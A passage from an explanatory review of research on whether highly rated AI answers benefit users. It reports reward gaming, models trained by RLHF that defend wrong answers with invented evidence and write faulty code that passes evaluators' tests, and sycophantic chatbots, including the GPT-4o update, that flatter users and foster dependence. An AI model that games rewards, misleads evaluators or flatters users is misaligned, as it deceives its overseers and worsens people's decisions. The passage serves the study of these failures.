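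A model can also collect points by writing more. If wrong claims aren't penalized, it can mention everything that might be on the list, and some of it may count. Zhu and colleagues therefore had their judge mark each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and averaged the marks. The table shows the car answers scored this way, using the three positive criteria with equal weights and requiring the costs to be right.

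| Answer | Monthly costs | What would change the decision | Next step | Reward with yes or no | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missing | Missing | Correct | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | Correct | Correct | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | Wrong | Missing | Correct | 0.33 | 0.00 |

With yes-or-no marks, an answer that omits the costs scores the same as one that gets them wrong, so Answers A and C tie. With the penalty, Answer C comes last. Nobody has to predict the $75 error either, because the judge can mark a claim as wrong under the ordinary criterion about costs.

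Late in training, responses averaged 5,223 tokens with yes-or-no marks and 4,738 with the penalty, and the HealthBench-Hard score was 3.7 points higher with the penalty. Zhu and colleagues also note that the yes-or-no model earned higher rewards in training despite its lower medical scores. This is weaker evidence of gaming, because the same response never scores lower with yes-or-no marks than with the penalty.

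As a model improves, more of its answers meet every criterion, so the rubric gives them all the same score. By the third pass through Zhu and colleagues' training questions, all eight answers to a question had the same reward in 7.7% of groups, usually a perfect score. Such groups give GRPO no training signal. The researchers therefore had a judge compare these answers in pairs, in both orders, and rewarded the winner only if the two verdicts matched. The judge chose the longer answer in exactly half of the 120 comparisons that counted.

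Those comparisons affected only 0.6% of groups, yet the IFEval score rose by 30 points. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of that rise may be luck. Their experts audited the criteria but did not rate the trained model's answers, so the study doesn't show whether people would find those answers more useful.

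## Do highly rated answers leave users better off?

Annotators usually rate an answer before anyone has used it. To find out whether highly rated answers benefit users, researchers have to observe what people decide, do or get right after reading one, and compare their results with those of people who saw a different answer or none. Few studies collect both ratings and outcomes, so some of the evidence is indirect.

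### Do people know which answer will help them?

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people multi-step mathematics and trivia questions. Each question came with two AI-written plans, which listed steps without revealing the answer. Participants chose the plan they thought would help more. They then received one of the two at random and had 180 seconds to find the answer, with a calculator or a web search.

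The researchers used 4,388 attempts to estimate which plan in each pair led to faster and more accurate work, adjusting for participants' skill. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one about 52% of the time in mathematics and 56% in trivia. Six reward models did little better, picking the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time.

Guessing would score 50%, but these figures probably slightly understate how well people picked the more helpful plan. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers must sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful, which pulls every result toward 50%. Participants were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had chosen as with the one they had rejected, a comparison that does not depend on those labels.

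In one question, people had to find how many three-point baskets a basketball player made per game, given that the player scored 345 points in 15 games and made four free throws and five two-point baskets in each. Most people preferred a plan that worked with totals for all 15 games, but only 30% of those who used it were right on their first try. The other plan started from 23 points per game, subtracted 14 and divided the remaining 9 by 3, and everyone who used it was right.

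In a sample of 100 failed attempts by people and AI agents, most failures came from carrying out a valid step badly, so an annotator who checked the steps themselves for errors would often have found none. But the questions all had short, checkable answers. When people ask for advice, their preferences may be more informative because they may know relevant things about their own lives.

### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

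In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork judged the reading answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The evaluators saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

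| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Each reading question had two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

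The conditions favored the models. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, too little time to read it all, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human judgment. The models had about 7 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the result shows that human evaluation can fail to detect over-optimization, in which a learned reward rises as quality falls. Human approval rose too, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that training was working.

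### Explanations and sources

An explanation can help a reader check an answer or just make the answer more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered difficult two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw AI responses that were right or wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. The table shows how often participants submitted the correct answer and how they rated the response's actionability from 1 to 7.

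| Response | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Actionability, right answer | Actionability, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 2.56 | 2.91 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.14 | 5.32 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 4.90 | 4.59 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 6.13 | 5.62 |

Explanations roughly doubled actionability ratings and made participants more likely to follow the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources helped participants accept right answers and reject wrong ones, although they clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

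Whether an explanation leaves users better off therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is p, the expected share of correct answers is:

- With an explanation: 78.2p + 17.2(1 − p)
- With sources: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

People do equally well with sources alone and with explanations when p is about 0.75. Below that, they do better with sources alone, although they rate explanations as more actionable. Above it, they do better with explanations. The exact threshold applies only to these questions, which the researchers chose because most people got them wrong without help.

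Contradictions in an explanation gave readers a chance to catch the error. One wrong response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions than on those with consistent explanations. Similarly, a user might catch the error in Answer C if the answer included the steps leading to $75 a month.

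### A good answer that the user cannot use

Even correct information may not affect what a user decides. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess as if they were at home. Participants had to list possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

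When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

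Some information was lost before the models made their suggestions, since they mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out necessary details. Users also did not reliably pick out the correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those the users finally listed.

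Bean and colleagues did not test whether annotators' ratings predicted these outcomes. But an annotator who read the models' responses to the full scenarios would have seen mostly good diagnoses, and not the trouble users had getting or recognizing them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Testing them properly would still require real users, because AI-simulated patients got better results than people did, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

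### Flattering advice

The studies of plans and medical scenarios used tasks with known answers. Personal advice rarely has a known answer, and users can favor advice that worsens their judgment.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

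| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who received sycophantic replies with those who did not. Neither effect differed significantly when participants were told that the reply came from an AI rather than a person, or when the reply had a warmer style. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants also rated the quality of its responses about 9% higher, both in the first experiment and in the live conversations.

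These outcomes are intentions, and the researchers did not check who later apologized. In the live conversations, some participants may also have been right about their conflict. At least for the imagined disputes, some of the gap could come from the other reply's criticism rather than from flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with a neutral AI did.

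Ibrahim and colleagues did find a difference over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic AI consistently rated their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The effect was small, and they spent no less time with other people.

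In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to cite objective advice. Asking users which AI they want to keep talking to therefore measures something other than the quality of its advice.

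### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

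The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably contributed because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

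User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Tests on existing datasets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off," but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when user tests look good. Annotation projects likewise need an independent check that high ratings cannot override.

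### What happens to ratings when users have regrets

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar conflict in everyday use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analyzed.

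The researchers also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among interactions with signs that harm had already occurred, the share was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or made value judgments in ways that did not reflect their own values. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it.

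Ratings can therefore reflect a harm once the user recognizes it. The evidence is partly circular, because the classifiers often identified harmful actions by whether the user expressed regret, and a user who has just done so is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also could not observe how the same users would have rated different answers.

The researchers tested whether a reward model would favor the disempowering answers that users seemed to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Selecting more strongly for answers the model scored highly neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones.

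### When ratings and outcomes agree, or outcomes do not change

People sometimes rate an answer highly because it helps them. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who used a chatbot designed to help them rethink beliefs about a breakup rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.92 out of 10. A control group that completed only a survey gave its app 5.80. A week later, 55.7% of the chatbot users who responded reported an insight from the session, compared with 22.8% of the control group, and the paper's title reports a sustained reduction in distress. These results are encouraging, but the insights, like the ratings, were self-reported, and a survey is a weak comparison.

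Negative ratings may be especially informative. OpenAI blamed user feedback for amplifying sycophancy, but noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In other studies, the differences in ratings were larger than any difference in results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from prioritizing accuracy to agreeing even when the user was wrong. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the accuracy-focused version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, the accuracy-focused one received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction.

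Another 198 people used the same versions for feedback on two emails. Their writing improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. An LLM graded the emails, and the ratings came from different people doing a different task. The study therefore shows that people disliked the more accurate assistant, but it does not show that the assistants they liked made their work worse.

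Two trials of longer-term support show a similar gap. In *Bloom* (2025), users of an exercise app with a language model rated its advice slightly more actionable than did users of a version without one, but physical activity rose by about the same amount in both groups. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations, but this effect faded over repeated sessions and the AI did not improve their psychosocial health.

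### Why developers rarely measure outcomes

Measuring outcomes takes time and cooperation. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. Participants logged their meals every day, used the chatbot at least five times a week and completed a weekly questionnaire about their emotions. The researchers checked the logs each morning, sent reminders and gave out weekly vouchers. The trial ended with 81 people in three groups.

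Effects on people's lives also tend to be smaller than effects on their opinions of an answer, so trials need many more participants. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

The effect size d is the difference between groups divided by the typical spread of scores. For the breakup chatbot's recommendation ratings, d was 0.92, which a study could reliably detect with 19 people per group. For the drop in social satisfaction among users of sycophantic AI, d was 0.20, which would require 400 per group. The nutrition trial had about 27 people per group, so it could reliably detect only a d of about 0.77 or more.

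An outcome can also mislead when it depends on luck. Suppose a user follows Answer B and repairs the car, but it fails after 12 months instead of 24. The repair then costs $200 a month, and the user may blame the answer even though its advice was good. Another user follows Answer C and enjoys the new car, but may never find out that it costs $25 a month more than the repair would have, or $600 over 24 months. Luck evens out across many randomly assigned users, but one user's outcome is weak evidence about an answer.

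### Other ways to measure usefulness

#### Asking again later

A delayed rating lets users report what happened when they followed the advice. *RLHS* (2025) supports delaying ratings with a proof that, as evaluators see more of the consequences, the difference they perceive between two AI systems approaches the true difference in benefit, with an error that shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that evaluators tend to prefer the better outcome once they see it.

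The low ratings from Claude users who expressed regret support the idea, but the wording of the question matters. Users of Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic AI still rated it as more helpful after three weeks, so asking "Was this conversation helpful?" again would not have revealed the drop in social satisfaction. Asking "What did you do, and would you do it again?" is more likely to produce a useful answer, though people who still believe something false will not report a problem.

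Asking annotators to imagine how a response's advice would turn out would be easier than tracking what happens to users. It might direct their attention away from how pleasant the response is to read, but they would still be guessing at the outcome.

#### Asking the person who asked

Users know their own circumstances better than annotators do, but that doesn't protect them from flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, participants judged advice about their own conflicts and still preferred the sycophantic AI. Someone other than the user should therefore check whether an answer is factually correct and whether it flatters the user.

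Readers can also miss differences that experts see. This happened in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, although readers did rate some chatbots' advice as significantly easier to follow than others'.

Researchers can record whether users come back without asking them anything, and this can reveal problems that ratings miss. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions but had no detectable effect on their votes for answers they watched being written. But return visits are a poor measure of benefit, because sycophancy also makes people more willing to return.

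#### Testing what people can do

Tests of task success have the best experimental support because they revealed failures that ratings did not. They can also be affordable. Balepur and colleagues' study cost about $4,000, less than a dollar per attempt, although some participants received course credit instead of money.

A test of advice can use an invented situation with an agreed answer, as Bean and colleagues did. A developer could show people one of the three answers about the car, then ask which option costs less per month if the repaired car lasts 24 months, and which if it lasts 12. Someone who has understood Answer B should choose repair at 24 months and replacement at 12, while someone who trusts Answer C would choose replacement both times. The test takes minutes and does not depend on how long a real car lasts, but it cannot show what people would do with their own money.

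AI agents are not yet a reliable substitute for human participants. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the plan that worked better for an agent also worked better for people only 57% of the time in mathematics and 63% in trivia.

Balepur and colleagues recommend training models on feedback from people's actual use of answers, but did not test this. They also warn against ignoring preferences altogether, since a model optimized only for success could become paternalistic. A developer could use preferences to choose between answers that help people equally well, and give preferences less weight when a more popular answer leads to worse decisions.
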